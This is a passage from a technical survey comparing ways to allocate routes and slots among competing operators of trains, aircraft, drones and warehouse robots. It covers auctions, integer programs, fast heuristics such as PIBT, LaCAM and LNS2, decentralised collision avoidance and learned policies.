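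To calculate which train benefits society more, the agency would need to know costs, fares and passenger numbers that commercial operators keep secret, whereas an auction needs only their bids. The main drawback for operators is that a company may win only some of the departures it bids for, and end up with too many or too few trains or with staff rosters that don't work. Broman and colleagues recommend auctions for passenger trains on the busiest lines and hours. For freight trains they recommend prices that rise and fall with demand, because freight companies can often accept a slot an hour later.

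Bids don't reliably show the value of subsidised commuter trains, because politicians set the fares and the public authority gets no clear signal of what one more departure is worth to passengers. Broman and colleagues propose that the agency calculate how much commuters lose in waiting, travel time and crowding each time it makes room for another express train, and use that loss as the minimum price for the slot. Suppose the first express train causes commuters a loss of 10, the second another 25 and the third another 60. If the highest bids are 70, 40 and 30, the agency sells two slots.

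The calculation relies on commuter authorities to request the timetable they really want. An authority that asks for more trains than it needs could make every express slot look more harmful, which would raise the slot's price. The proposal had not been tested when Broman and colleagues described it, and some of their interviewees did not want an auction to take as long as a month.

Svedberg describes a related Swedish plan that would auction only the most sought-after slots a year ahead and use the results to set prices in a later spot market. Aronsson, Broman and Odolinski (2024), in *Feasibility study on using Socio-Economic Cost Criteria in Case of Capacity Shortages*, examine a common European method of deciding between requests by their calculated costs to society. This method avoids the objections to bidding, but the agency has to estimate what each delay costs, which an auction would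 find out from the operators.

### Planning flights by integer program

Air traffic needs less planning than rail. Borndörfer and colleagues point out that planes need fixed times only for take-off and landing, while a train's whole route has to fit the timetable. The scarce resources in air traffic are runway slots and the number of aircraft that controllers can handle in one sector of airspace.

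Dimitris Bertsimas and Sarah Stock Patterson published an influential integer program for this problem in 1998, in *The Air Traffic Flow Management Problem with Enroute Capacities*. In the basic model, each flight crosses a fixed sequence of sectors. The variable *w*(*f*, *j*, *t*) is 1 if flight *f* has entered sector *j* by time *t*. If *k* is the next sector and crossing *j* takes at least *ℓ* steps, the main constraints are:

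- A flight that has entered a sector has still entered it later: *w*(*f*, *j*, *t*) ≤ *w*(*f*, *j*, *t* + 1).
- It cannot reach the next sector too soon: *w*(*f*, *k*, *t* + *ℓ*) ≤ *w*(*f*, *j*, *t*).
- The number of aircraft in the sector, Σ [*w*(*f*, *j*, *t*) − *w*(*f*, *k*, *t*)] over all flights, is at most its capacity.

Similar constraints limit departures and arrivals at each airport. The objective is the total cost of delay. A minute of delay costs more in the air than on the ground, so the solver tends to hold planes at the gate.

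The first two constraints each compare two variables, with coefficients 1 and −1. Constraints of this kind alone form a totally unimodular matrix, so fractional solutions can arise only from the capacity limits. Bertsimas and Stock Patterson solved realistic problems with several thousand flights. This is far more than exact path planners can handle, but the routes are fixed and a sector can hold many aircraft at once.

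The program needs the cost of a minute of delay for each flight. That cost depends on connecting passengers and crews, and only the airline has that information. The cheapest plan may also put most of the delay on one airline.

### Airlines trade slots without money

The United States solved part of the information problem by changing how it assigns arrival slots. When bad weather reduces an airport's capacity, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds flights at their departure airports and gives each one a later arrival slot. It used to assign these slots from the airlines' latest reports, so an airline that reported a delay or cancellation could lose its place, which discouraged reporting. Since the late 1990s the FAA has assigned slots in the order of the original schedule, a method called ration-by-schedule. An airline keeps its slots when it cancels a flight and can move its other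 flights among them.

A second rule, compression, rewards an airline for giving up a slot that it cannot use. Suppose airline A has the slots at 10:00 and 10:20 and cancels its first flight, and its second flight cannot arrive before 10:10. Airline B has the 10:10 slot and could land at 10:00. Compression moves B's flight to 10:00 and A's second flight to 10:10, so both land ten minutes earlier and the 10:20 slot becomes free for another airline.

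Thomas Vossen and Michael Ball (2006), in *Slot Trading Opportunities in Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*, interpret compression as barter with the agency as mediator, and extend it to trades of two slots for two. Suppose airline A has a half-empty plane at 10:00 and a full one at 10:30 that cannot land before 10:20. Airline B has an urgent flight at 10:10 and a less urgent one at 10:20. If they swap both pairs of slots, each airline lands its more important flight ten minutes earlier and its other flight ten minutes later. The total delay is the same, but both airlines are better off. An integer program picks a compatible set of trades from all the offers.

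Airlines don't have to state their costs, because each offers only trades it likes. But barter requires something to trade, and agent 1 has no second slot to offer at the junction.

Schedule order is also harder to apply to a whole network, where rationing each airport and sector separately can assign a flight incompatible times. Dimitris Bertsimas and Shubham Gupta (2016), in *Fairness and Collaboration in Network Air Traffic Flow Management*, put fairness into the integer program instead. They limit either the number of pairs of flights that arrive in the reverse of their scheduled order or the total amount by which flights overtake each other. A second program then lets airlines trade, which is useful because the fairness measure treats urgent and unimportant flights alike. On six days of national data, the programs took less than 30 minutes for up to 25 airports.

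The FAA still uses schedule order and compression in its ground delay programmes. Eurocontrol, Europe's network manager, also assigns delay slots in the order flights planned to reach the congested place. Neither charges airlines for a better position.

In 2008 the US government planned to auction some of the long-term slots at New York's three main airports. Airlines and the Port Authority, which runs the airports, went to court, arguing that the FAA had no legal power to sell slots. A federal appeals court halted the auction that December, and the government withdrew the plan in 2009. Airlines do buy slots from one another at London's Heathrow airport, where the money goes to the airline that gives up the slot. In New York, they would have paid the government for slots they already regarded as theirs. Payments to the previous holder are easier to accept, but the holder then has a reason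 to exaggerate what the slot is worth to it.

### Drones: first come, first served

Few drone operators have established claims to routes, so regulators could introduce payments before operators regard routes as their own. The European Union has not done so. Its regulation on U-space, the airspace where automated services coordinate drones, has applied since January 2023. It gives priority to special operations such as police and rescue flights. Service providers process other requests of equal priority in the order they arrive.

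This rule is simple and requires no information about costs, but it rewards early filing. At the junction, agent 2 would go first if it filed first. An operator that inspects power lines can file days ahead, while one that delivers hot meals learns of its flights only minutes before. Unless there is a charge for unused requests, operators also gain by filing for flights that may never take place.

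Sven Seuken, Paul Friedrich and Ludwig Dierks (2022), in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, argue that regulators need market design to do better. From interviews with regulators, public bodies and companies, they derive five requirements: a system should be efficient, fair, simple, hard to manipulate and able to handle heavy traffic. These requirements conflict, since first come, first served does well on simplicity and handling heavy traffic, while VCG payments do well on efficiency and preventing manipulation. The paper surveys possible designs and leaves the choice between them to later research. Friedrich and colleagues add that some proposals for resolving drone conflicts make each operator work out its own path before submitting a request, which shifts the computation to the operators.

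American practice also relies on sharing plans. Since 2024 the delivery companies Wing and Zipline have shared airspace around Dallas and exchanged their planned routes to avoid each other. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for long-distance drone flights that would have operators coordinate through approved data services. Neither the Dallas arrangement nor the FAA proposal involves selling priority.

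Proposals with payments, including the vertiport auction by Su and colleagues, have been tested only in simulation. *Paying for Space*, from September 2026, fixes the landing times before the mechanism starts, so the payments affect how the aircraft share the approach but not who lands first, which is what rival operators are most likely to disagree about.

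## How does the approach compare with heuristic and decentralised methods?

A railway that plans its timetable a year ahead can wait days for a solver to finish a mixed integer program. A warehouse may need new paths for a thousand robots every few seconds, so it uses a fast heuristic or lets each robot decide for itself. The choice between these methods depends on how soon each returns a usable plan, how many agents it can handle, what information it needs, and whether it proves how good its plan is. When the agents have different owners, the choice also depends on whether each agent would follow its path and report its costs truthfully.

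### Moving everyone one step at a time

Many fast central planners build on priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), which chooses only the next step for every agent. In order of priority, each agent takes the unreserved cell closest to its goal, choosing among its own cell and the neighbouring ones. If the cell is occupied by an agent that has not yet moved, the occupant inherits the priority and must move out first. If it can't, the agent that wanted the cell tries its next-best one. An agent's priority rises by one for every step it spends away from its goal and resets when it arrives.

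PIBT does not use delay costs. At the junction, both agents are equally far from their goals, so it breaks the tie arbitrarily, and the delay cost is 1 or 3 depending on which agent enters the centre first.

PIBT can handle thousands of agents, but because it looks only one step ahead, agents can block one another permanently. *Goal-Branching LaCAM* (Chang and Harabor, 2026) describes a robot that sits on its goal at the mouth of a dead end that two others must enter. The first robot has to leave the dead end and get past one of the others, which is possible only at a side pocket further along the corridor. PIBT never proposes a detour that takes the robot four cells from its goal, so the robots push one another back and forth.

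*LaCAM* (Okumura, 2023) adds a search that can get out of such situations. It searches over configurations, each of which lists the positions of all agents at one time. With 400 agents and five possible actions each, a configuration can have up to about 10²⁸⁰ successors, so LaCAM generates them one at a time. At first, PIBT chooses every move. If the search returns to the same configuration, LaCAM fixes the next move of one agent and PIBT chooses the rest. LaCAM then tries that agent's other moves, then combinations of moves for two agents, and so on. In the worst case it tries every combination, so it always finds a plan if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.

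Okumura tested LaCAM with 400 agents on a 32 by 32 grid with a fifth of the cells blocked, so the agents filled nearly half of the free cells. LaCAM solved every case, in a median time of about one second, while older heuristic planners mostly failed to solve them within 30 seconds. Okumura also tested LaCAM with up to 10,000 agents.

A later version, LaCAM\*, keeps searching after it finds its first plan and converges to the optimum given enough time. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (March 2026) call it the state of the art in *A Lightweight Traffic Map for Efficient Anytime LaCAM*. They improve its plans by building a map of congestion during the search and steering agents around busy places. Earlier methods computed guide paths before the search, which was slow on large problems and improved only the first plan.

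Chang and Harabor deal with jams by giving the blocking agents temporary goals, trying several options as branches of the search. On mazes and rooms where agents filled 60 to 90% of the free cells, their method solved 89% of runs within 30 seconds, compared with 44% for LaCAM\*. Both methods solved every run on 32 of the 33 maps in a public benchmark, with up to 1,000 agents, so finding some plan quickly is no longer the difficult part on such maps.

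### Repairing a plan that collides

LNS2, the neighbourhood search that Lam and colleagues combined with their exact solver, also works on its own. Li, Chen and colleagues describe in *MAPF-LNS2* how it repairs a plan that still contains collisions. In each round, it picks a group of agents and replans them one at a time in random order. Each agent gets the path with the fewest collisions, or the shortest such path if several tie. The new paths replace the old ones unless the number of colliding pairs has risen. Once no collisions remain, a planner can use the same kind of step to lower the cost.

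At the junction, the starting plan sends both agents directly through the centre. If LNS2 replans agent 1 alone, agent 1 waits and the delay cost is 3. The resulting plan is an equilibrium, so replanning one agent at a time cannot improve it. Replanning both agents, with agent 1 first, gives the best plan, but this plan counts as better only if the planner weights each agent's delay by that agent's cost.

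LNS2 solved 80% of the benchmark's random cases with the largest numbers of agents within five minutes. Within an hour, it could plan for 8,000 agents on a congested warehouse map. When it runs out of time, only a few collisions usually remain, which many applications can tolerate. LNS2 gives no bound on the solution's cost and cannot determine whether a problem has no solution.

### How far are the fast plans from the optimum?

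Okumura compared several planners' results with the optimum on six small puzzles that require close coordination. The table gives the total travel time in steps.

| Puzzle | Optimum | LaCAM (median of five runs) | LNS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 16 | 19 | No plan |
| Corners | 32 | 47 | 32 |
| Tunnel | 53 | 190 | No plan |
| String | 20 | 66 | 20 |
| Loop-chain | 121 | 1,752 | No plan |
| Connector | 80 | 168 | 80 |

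PIBT on its own solved none of these puzzles. LaCAM solved all of them in under 0.2 seconds, but its plans had objective values between 1.2 and 14.5 times the optimum. LNS2 solved only three and found the optimum each time. The exact search took six and a half minutes on the connector puzzle, which has only a few agents.

For larger problems, researchers usually judge a plan by dividing its cost by the sum of the agents' shortest paths. That sum is a good lower bound on the optimal cost when agents rarely meet, but a poor one in a crowd. In Chang and Harabor's densest cases, the median plan cost 60 to 360 times this bound, and over 900 times on one maze. When agents fill 90% of the cells, they have to shuffle around like tiles in a sliding puzzle, so the optimal cost is probably far above the bound. It is unknown how much of the excess could be avoided.

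A solver based on the path model can give a tighter bound, as when branch-and-cut-and-price (BCP) runs together with LNS2.

### Competitions and commercial planners

The League of Robot Runners is a competition for planners that control robots with a continuous stream of tasks. The planner has one second of computing time per step, and its score is the number of tasks completed. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) compares new runs of two competition entries with a planner that an AI coding agent wrote under human direction, in 42 hours and for about $700. The two entries were the best from 2024, the latest round with published archives, in the category where planners both assign tasks and plan paths.

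On five cases with 100 to 800 robots, the new planner completed 7 to 35% more tasks than the better of the two entries. The largest gain came with 800 robots on a map with 819 free cells, where it completed 4,253 tasks in 2,000 steps, compared with 3,151 for the better entry. The new planner uses the established ideas of planning one step at a time on crowded maps and replanning groups of robots on emptier ones.

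The coding agents also wrote a planner for simulated warehouses with realistic vehicle shapes and speeds. In a warehouse with 65 robots, it completed 775 orders an hour, compared with 488 for a commercial planner tuned for that site. The new planner starts a movement only if all robots could still return afterwards to a set of known safe positions. Eder and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the robots never collide and every accepted order is eventually completed unless someone withdraws or replaces it. The proof does not bound how far the planner's throughput is from the best possible.

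These scores are hard to apply to rival operators. The competition planner lets robots swap tasks they have not started, which suits a single owner but not two firms with their own parcels. The competition also has no fairness rule for tasks, so a planner can score well while leaving one robot stuck for a long time, and the firm that owns that robot would object.

### Would rival operators accept a fast central plan?

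PIBT and LaCAM do not use the agents' costs when planning, so an agent cannot gain by lying about them. But this also means an urgent agent cannot get through faster. If the planner gave priority according to declared costs, agents would have a reason to exaggerate them.

A planner could use the fast methods without giving agents an incentive to misreport their costs. It would run LaCAM a hundred times with different random choices before reading any costs, then pick the plan with the lowest reported social cost and charge VCG payments calculated within this set. Agents would then do best by reporting truthfully, as with the sampled rankings of Friedrich and colleagues, but the sample has the same weakness as those rankings when many agents meet.

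An agent might also want to leave its path, because LaCAM does not check whether the agent has a shorter path around the others. The planner can fix this by letting agents switch to their best responses in turn until none can gain. An agent's shortest path does not depend on its cost per step, so the planner can adjust all hundred plans this way before it reads the costs. If every agent travels, the chosen plan is then an equilibrium and the payments still make truthful reporting best. This requires a central planner that can enforce the reserved places and times.

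### Robots that avoid each other without a planner

In reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each robot observes the positions and velocities of nearby robots and assumes that they will keep their course. It then chooses the collision-free velocity closest to its preferred one, assuming that the other robots will do their share of the avoiding. The method needs no central planner, messages or information about costs.

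In *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*, Imran, Peters and colleagues (2026) compared NH-ORCA, a version of ORCA for wheeled robots, with their own planner in 100 random scenarios with three robots. Robots using NH-ORCA took 17.8 seconds on average to reach their goals, against 16.1 seconds for those using the other planner. The NH-ORCA robots took slightly shorter paths but passed closer to one another.

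NH-ORCA failed in a scenario where one robot did not do its share of the collision avoidance, and another robot became trapped between the remaining two. A self-interested robot has a reason not to do its share, because it can stay on its own course if the others are going to swerve anyway.

Imran and colleagues' planner treats the scene as a potential game. It lists the ways each robot could pass the others on the left or right, and combines these choices across robots. A mixed integer program would represent the same choices with binary variables. The planner scores each combination for length, smoothness and crowding, then computes continuous trajectories only for the most promising ones. In repeated trials, the best combination always ranked in the top three with three robots, the top eight with four and the top 22 with five.

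This planner found a way around the uncooperative robot and, in a physical test, around an unpredictable pedestrian. But it does not scale well. Each planning step took about 22 milliseconds with three robots, 168 with five and more than a second with six. The method also assumes that the planner can observe every robot's state, and in the physical test it ran on a central computer.

### Learned policies

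A learned policy is usually a neural network that each robot runs separately. It takes only the robot's surroundings as input, often a square of 11 by 11 cells, and outputs the next move. Developers train it by having it imitate a good planner or learn by trial and error in simulation. Once trained, it is quick to run.

In *Judgelight*, Tang, Koenig and Bıyık (2026) ran five learned planners and LaCAM on 3,296 test cases. LaCAM brought every agent to its goal in 3,270 of them. SCRIMP and DCC, whose agents communicate with each other, did so in 2,699 and 1,799. RAILGUN, a single network that plans centrally for all the agents, succeeded in 1,041 cases, MAMBA in 230 and Follower in 110. Follower was designed for agents that keep receiving new tasks, so it is poorly suited to a test in which every agent must be parked at its goal at the end.

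Learned policies tend to move robots back and forth, sometimes even when no other robot is near. Because they choose one move at a time, they may never settle on a route around an obstacle. They can also choose moves that would cause collisions. Developers often make the robots wait instead, or use the network's preferences to order the moves that PIBT tries.

Learned methods have had more success in continuous operation. According to Tang and colleagues, the imitation-based policy SILLM plans faster and completes more tasks than search methods in certain settings, and DeepFleet, trained on data from real warehouses, raised the efficiency of Amazon's warehouse operations by 10%. In both cases, a robot that briefly takes a wrong turn does little harm. Amazon also owns all the robots, so DeepFleet does not have to coordinate self-interested agents.

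These policies do not guarantee that a rival's robot would follow its suggested move, and they usually cannot represent how urgent each trip is. Wang and colleagues list path finding with mixed motives as a direction for future research.

### Bidding over who swerves

Robots can also negotiate locally when their paths are about to conflict. In *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026) let them bid for the right to stay on course. The method checks whether the robots' intended movements would break a safety condition, such as a minimum distance between them. If so, it calculates the total correction *S* that the robots must make together.

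The robots then divide one unit of "avoidance credit". If robot *i* receives a share *cᵢ*, its part of the correction is

*S*(1 − *cᵢ*) / Σⱼ(1 − *cⱼ*).

The robots bid for credit, and a robot with all the credit does not have to swerve. Each bid states a price per unit and the amount requested. The auction allocates credit to the highest prices first and charges VCG payments based on the bids. The robots adjust their bids in turn until none would change its bid. Under the method's assumptions, the resulting division of credit has the highest total value, and no robot has to reveal its full preferences.

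Corbin and colleagues tested this on four small robots, each programmed to value credit eight times as much after every encounter. One robot met the other three in succession, and its share of the credit rose from 50% in the first encounter to 71% in the second and 92% in the third. Over the whole run, it turned 35% less than under a standard controller that ignores preferences. The four robots together turned about as much as under the standard controller, and they kept a safe distance throughout.

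The test shows that the auction follows the robots' valuations, but the experimenters chose those valuations. Robots also bid at the start of an encounter, before they know how much correction it will require, so an auction like this can be truthful about a robot's share of the effort without revealing how much effort that share will involve. Like the junction auctions discussed earlier, it also leaves out the effect on later encounters.

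The method also depends on what each robot reports it would otherwise do. Suppose two robots share the credit equally and need a total correction of 1, so each swerves by 0.5. If robot 1 falsely claims that it intends to turn towards robot 2 by 1, the required correction rises to 2 and each robot must contribute 1. Robot 1 does so by giving up a turn it never intended to make, while robot 2 does all the swerving. The payments do not prevent this lie if the shares stay equal, because they depend only on the bids.

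### What would a fair comparison require?

Published success rates often measure different things. BCP solved 54% of its test cases within five minutes, while LaCAM\* solved nearly all of its benchmark cases within 30 seconds. But BCP must prove that its plan is optimal for a case to count as solved, whereas LaCAM\* only has to find a plan without collisions.

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers and found that classical methods were typically tested on larger problems, with up to 1,000 agents or more, while most tests of learned methods used 10 to 100. A fair test would run all methods on the same maps and computers with the same time limits. It would compare solution costs only on cases that all the methods solved, as Chang and Harabor do, because weaker methods would otherwise look better by solving only the easy cases. On crowded maps, it would also need a tighter lower bound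 than the sum of the shortest paths.

The benchmarks behind the results in this section lack almost all of the measurements that are important for self-interested agents. They add up travel time or count completed tasks as if one owner bore all the costs. They don't give agents different delay costs or measure how much an agent could gain by leaving its path or lying. Studies of mechanisms are also hard to compare with one another. For example, Friedrich and colleagues could not obtain the code for a rival auction.

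### Is the grid the wrong model?

An exact solver proves that a plan is optimal only within its model, so a heuristic plan in continuous time can be better than a proven optimum on a grid. With the 17% saving that Combrink and colleagues found on open maps, a grid optimum of 100 corresponds to a continuous optimum of 83. A heuristic plan 10% above the continuous optimum would come to about 91, which is still below the grid optimum.

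This objection is strong on open floors, where agents can cut corners, but weaker in narrow aisles, where cutting corners saves less and coordination is usually harder. It also applies to any heuristic that moves agents on the same grid, including the standard versions of PIBT and LaCAM.

When agents could make only the four straight moves, continuous time and exact vehicle shapes saved at most a few per cent where the bounds were tight enough to tell. On one maze with large robots, the bounds were looser, and the saving could have been anything from nothing to 10%. The comparison covers only numbers of agents for which an exact grid solver succeeded often enough, so it gives little evidence about denser traffic. Combrink and colleagues expect the saving to be larger for real vehicles, which usually cannot follow a grid plan exactly.

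A mixed integer program could include diagonal moves by using shorter time steps. If a straight move takes seven steps and a diagonal one takes ten, the ratio is 1.43, close to the true 1.41. But the program then covers seven times as many steps and needs extra constraints for pairs of moves in which the vehicles would overlap.

Heuristics are also moving away from the simple grid. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) adapts PIBT to warehouse vehicles by planning several steps ahead. When one vehicle's planned path crosses the path a second vehicle needs to come to a stop, the second inherits priority. LaCAM's search over configurations needs no changes. The warehouse planner by Eder and colleagues also works with vehicle shapes and realistic speeds.

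### Integer programs that repair other plans

A mixed integer program can also improve a plan that another method has produced. Judgelight finds loops, in which an agent leaves a cell and later returns to it, and uses a program to choose which loops to replace with waiting in that cell. The program has a binary variable for each possible replacement and maximises the number of moves saved.

Some replacements depend on others. Suppose agent 1 moves from cell *A* to *B* and back, while agent 2 moves from *C* to *A* and back. Agent 1 can stay in *A* only if agent 2 stays in *C*. The program enforces this with the constraint *y*₁ ≤ *y*₂, where *y*₁ and *y*₂ represent the two replacements. Making both replacements saves four moves. Further constraints prevent an agent's replacements from overlapping in time and stop two agents from waiting in the same cell.

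Choosing the best set of replacements is NP-hard, but Tang and colleagues found that the repair took less than a second in about 97% of the cases in which all agents had reached their goals. It reduced moves by roughly 20 to 40%, mostly for learned planners. LaCAM's plans contain fewer loops. For very long back-and-forth movements, they first remove some loops with a simple rule, so the repair may not be the best possible.

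This measure ignores time spent waiting. Replacing a loop with a wait leaves the rest of the path unchanged, so the agent arrives at the same time unless the loop starts and ends at its goal. This helps operators who pay for energy and wear, but usually not those who lose money mainly through delay. Solving the program also proves only that the repair is optimal, and a completely different plan might be much better.

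Another hybrid takes advantage of the fact that interchangeable agents are easier to plan for. *Asymmetric Decomposition for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Unassigned Agents* (Jin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) deals with robots that have tasks and idle robots that may be in their way. Conflict-based search plans paths for the working robots, and a minimum-cost flow moves the idle robots, which are interchangeable, out of the way. If the idle robots have nowhere to go, the flow calculation identifies the reserved places and times that block them, and the search branches on these. The working robots get the lowest possible total travel time, and the idle ones move as little as possible given those paths.

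In one small example, a robot needs four steps if the idle robots stay where they are. If the idle robots drive to a parking area, the robot needs only two steps, but the idle robots make three moves. With the new method, the robot also needs two steps, and the idle robots make only one move. In a laboratory test with real robots, the fleet travelled 40.8% less with the new method than with the parking method.

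The objective gives the idle robots' movements a lower priority than any delay to the working ones. A firm whose robots are idle might refuse to move them for a competitor without compensation. The planner could use the flow calculation to work out what the movements cost, but the method does not include payments.

### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods on the criteria from the start of this section. "Compliance" means the plan is an equilibrium. The agent counts come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide to scale.

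| Method | Proven quality | Agents | First plan | Information needed | Compliance | Truthful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integer program (BCP) | Optimal, or a known gap | Low hundreds | Often late | All starts, goals and costs | Yes | With VCG payments, if solved exactly |
| LNS2 | None | Up to 8,000 | Seconds to an hour | All starts and goals | Not guaranteed | Does not use costs |
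| LaCAM\* | Optimal only with enough time | 1,000 or more | Usually within seconds | All starts and goals | Not guaranteed | Does not use costs |
| PIBT | None, and agents may never arrive | Thousands | Next step at once | All positions and goals | Not guaranteed | Does not use costs |
| Sampled rankings with payments | Best plan in the sample | Over 1,800 | Depends on sample size | All starts, goals, costs and values | Yes, if reservations are enforced | Yes |
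| NH-ORCA | None | 3 in the test described | Next move at once | Nearby positions and velocities | No, a robot can leave the avoiding to others | Does not use costs |
| Game-based planner (Imran and colleagues) | A local equilibrium | Up to about 5 | Under 0.2 seconds | All positions and goals | Only against small changes | Not addressed |
| Learned policies | None | Mostly 10 to 100 in tests | Next move at once | Usually a local view | Not guaranteed | Usually do not use costs |
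| Local bidding (Corbin and colleagues) | Best split of one correction | 4 | During the encounter | Bids and intended movements | Only for the bids | For bids, but not for intended movements |
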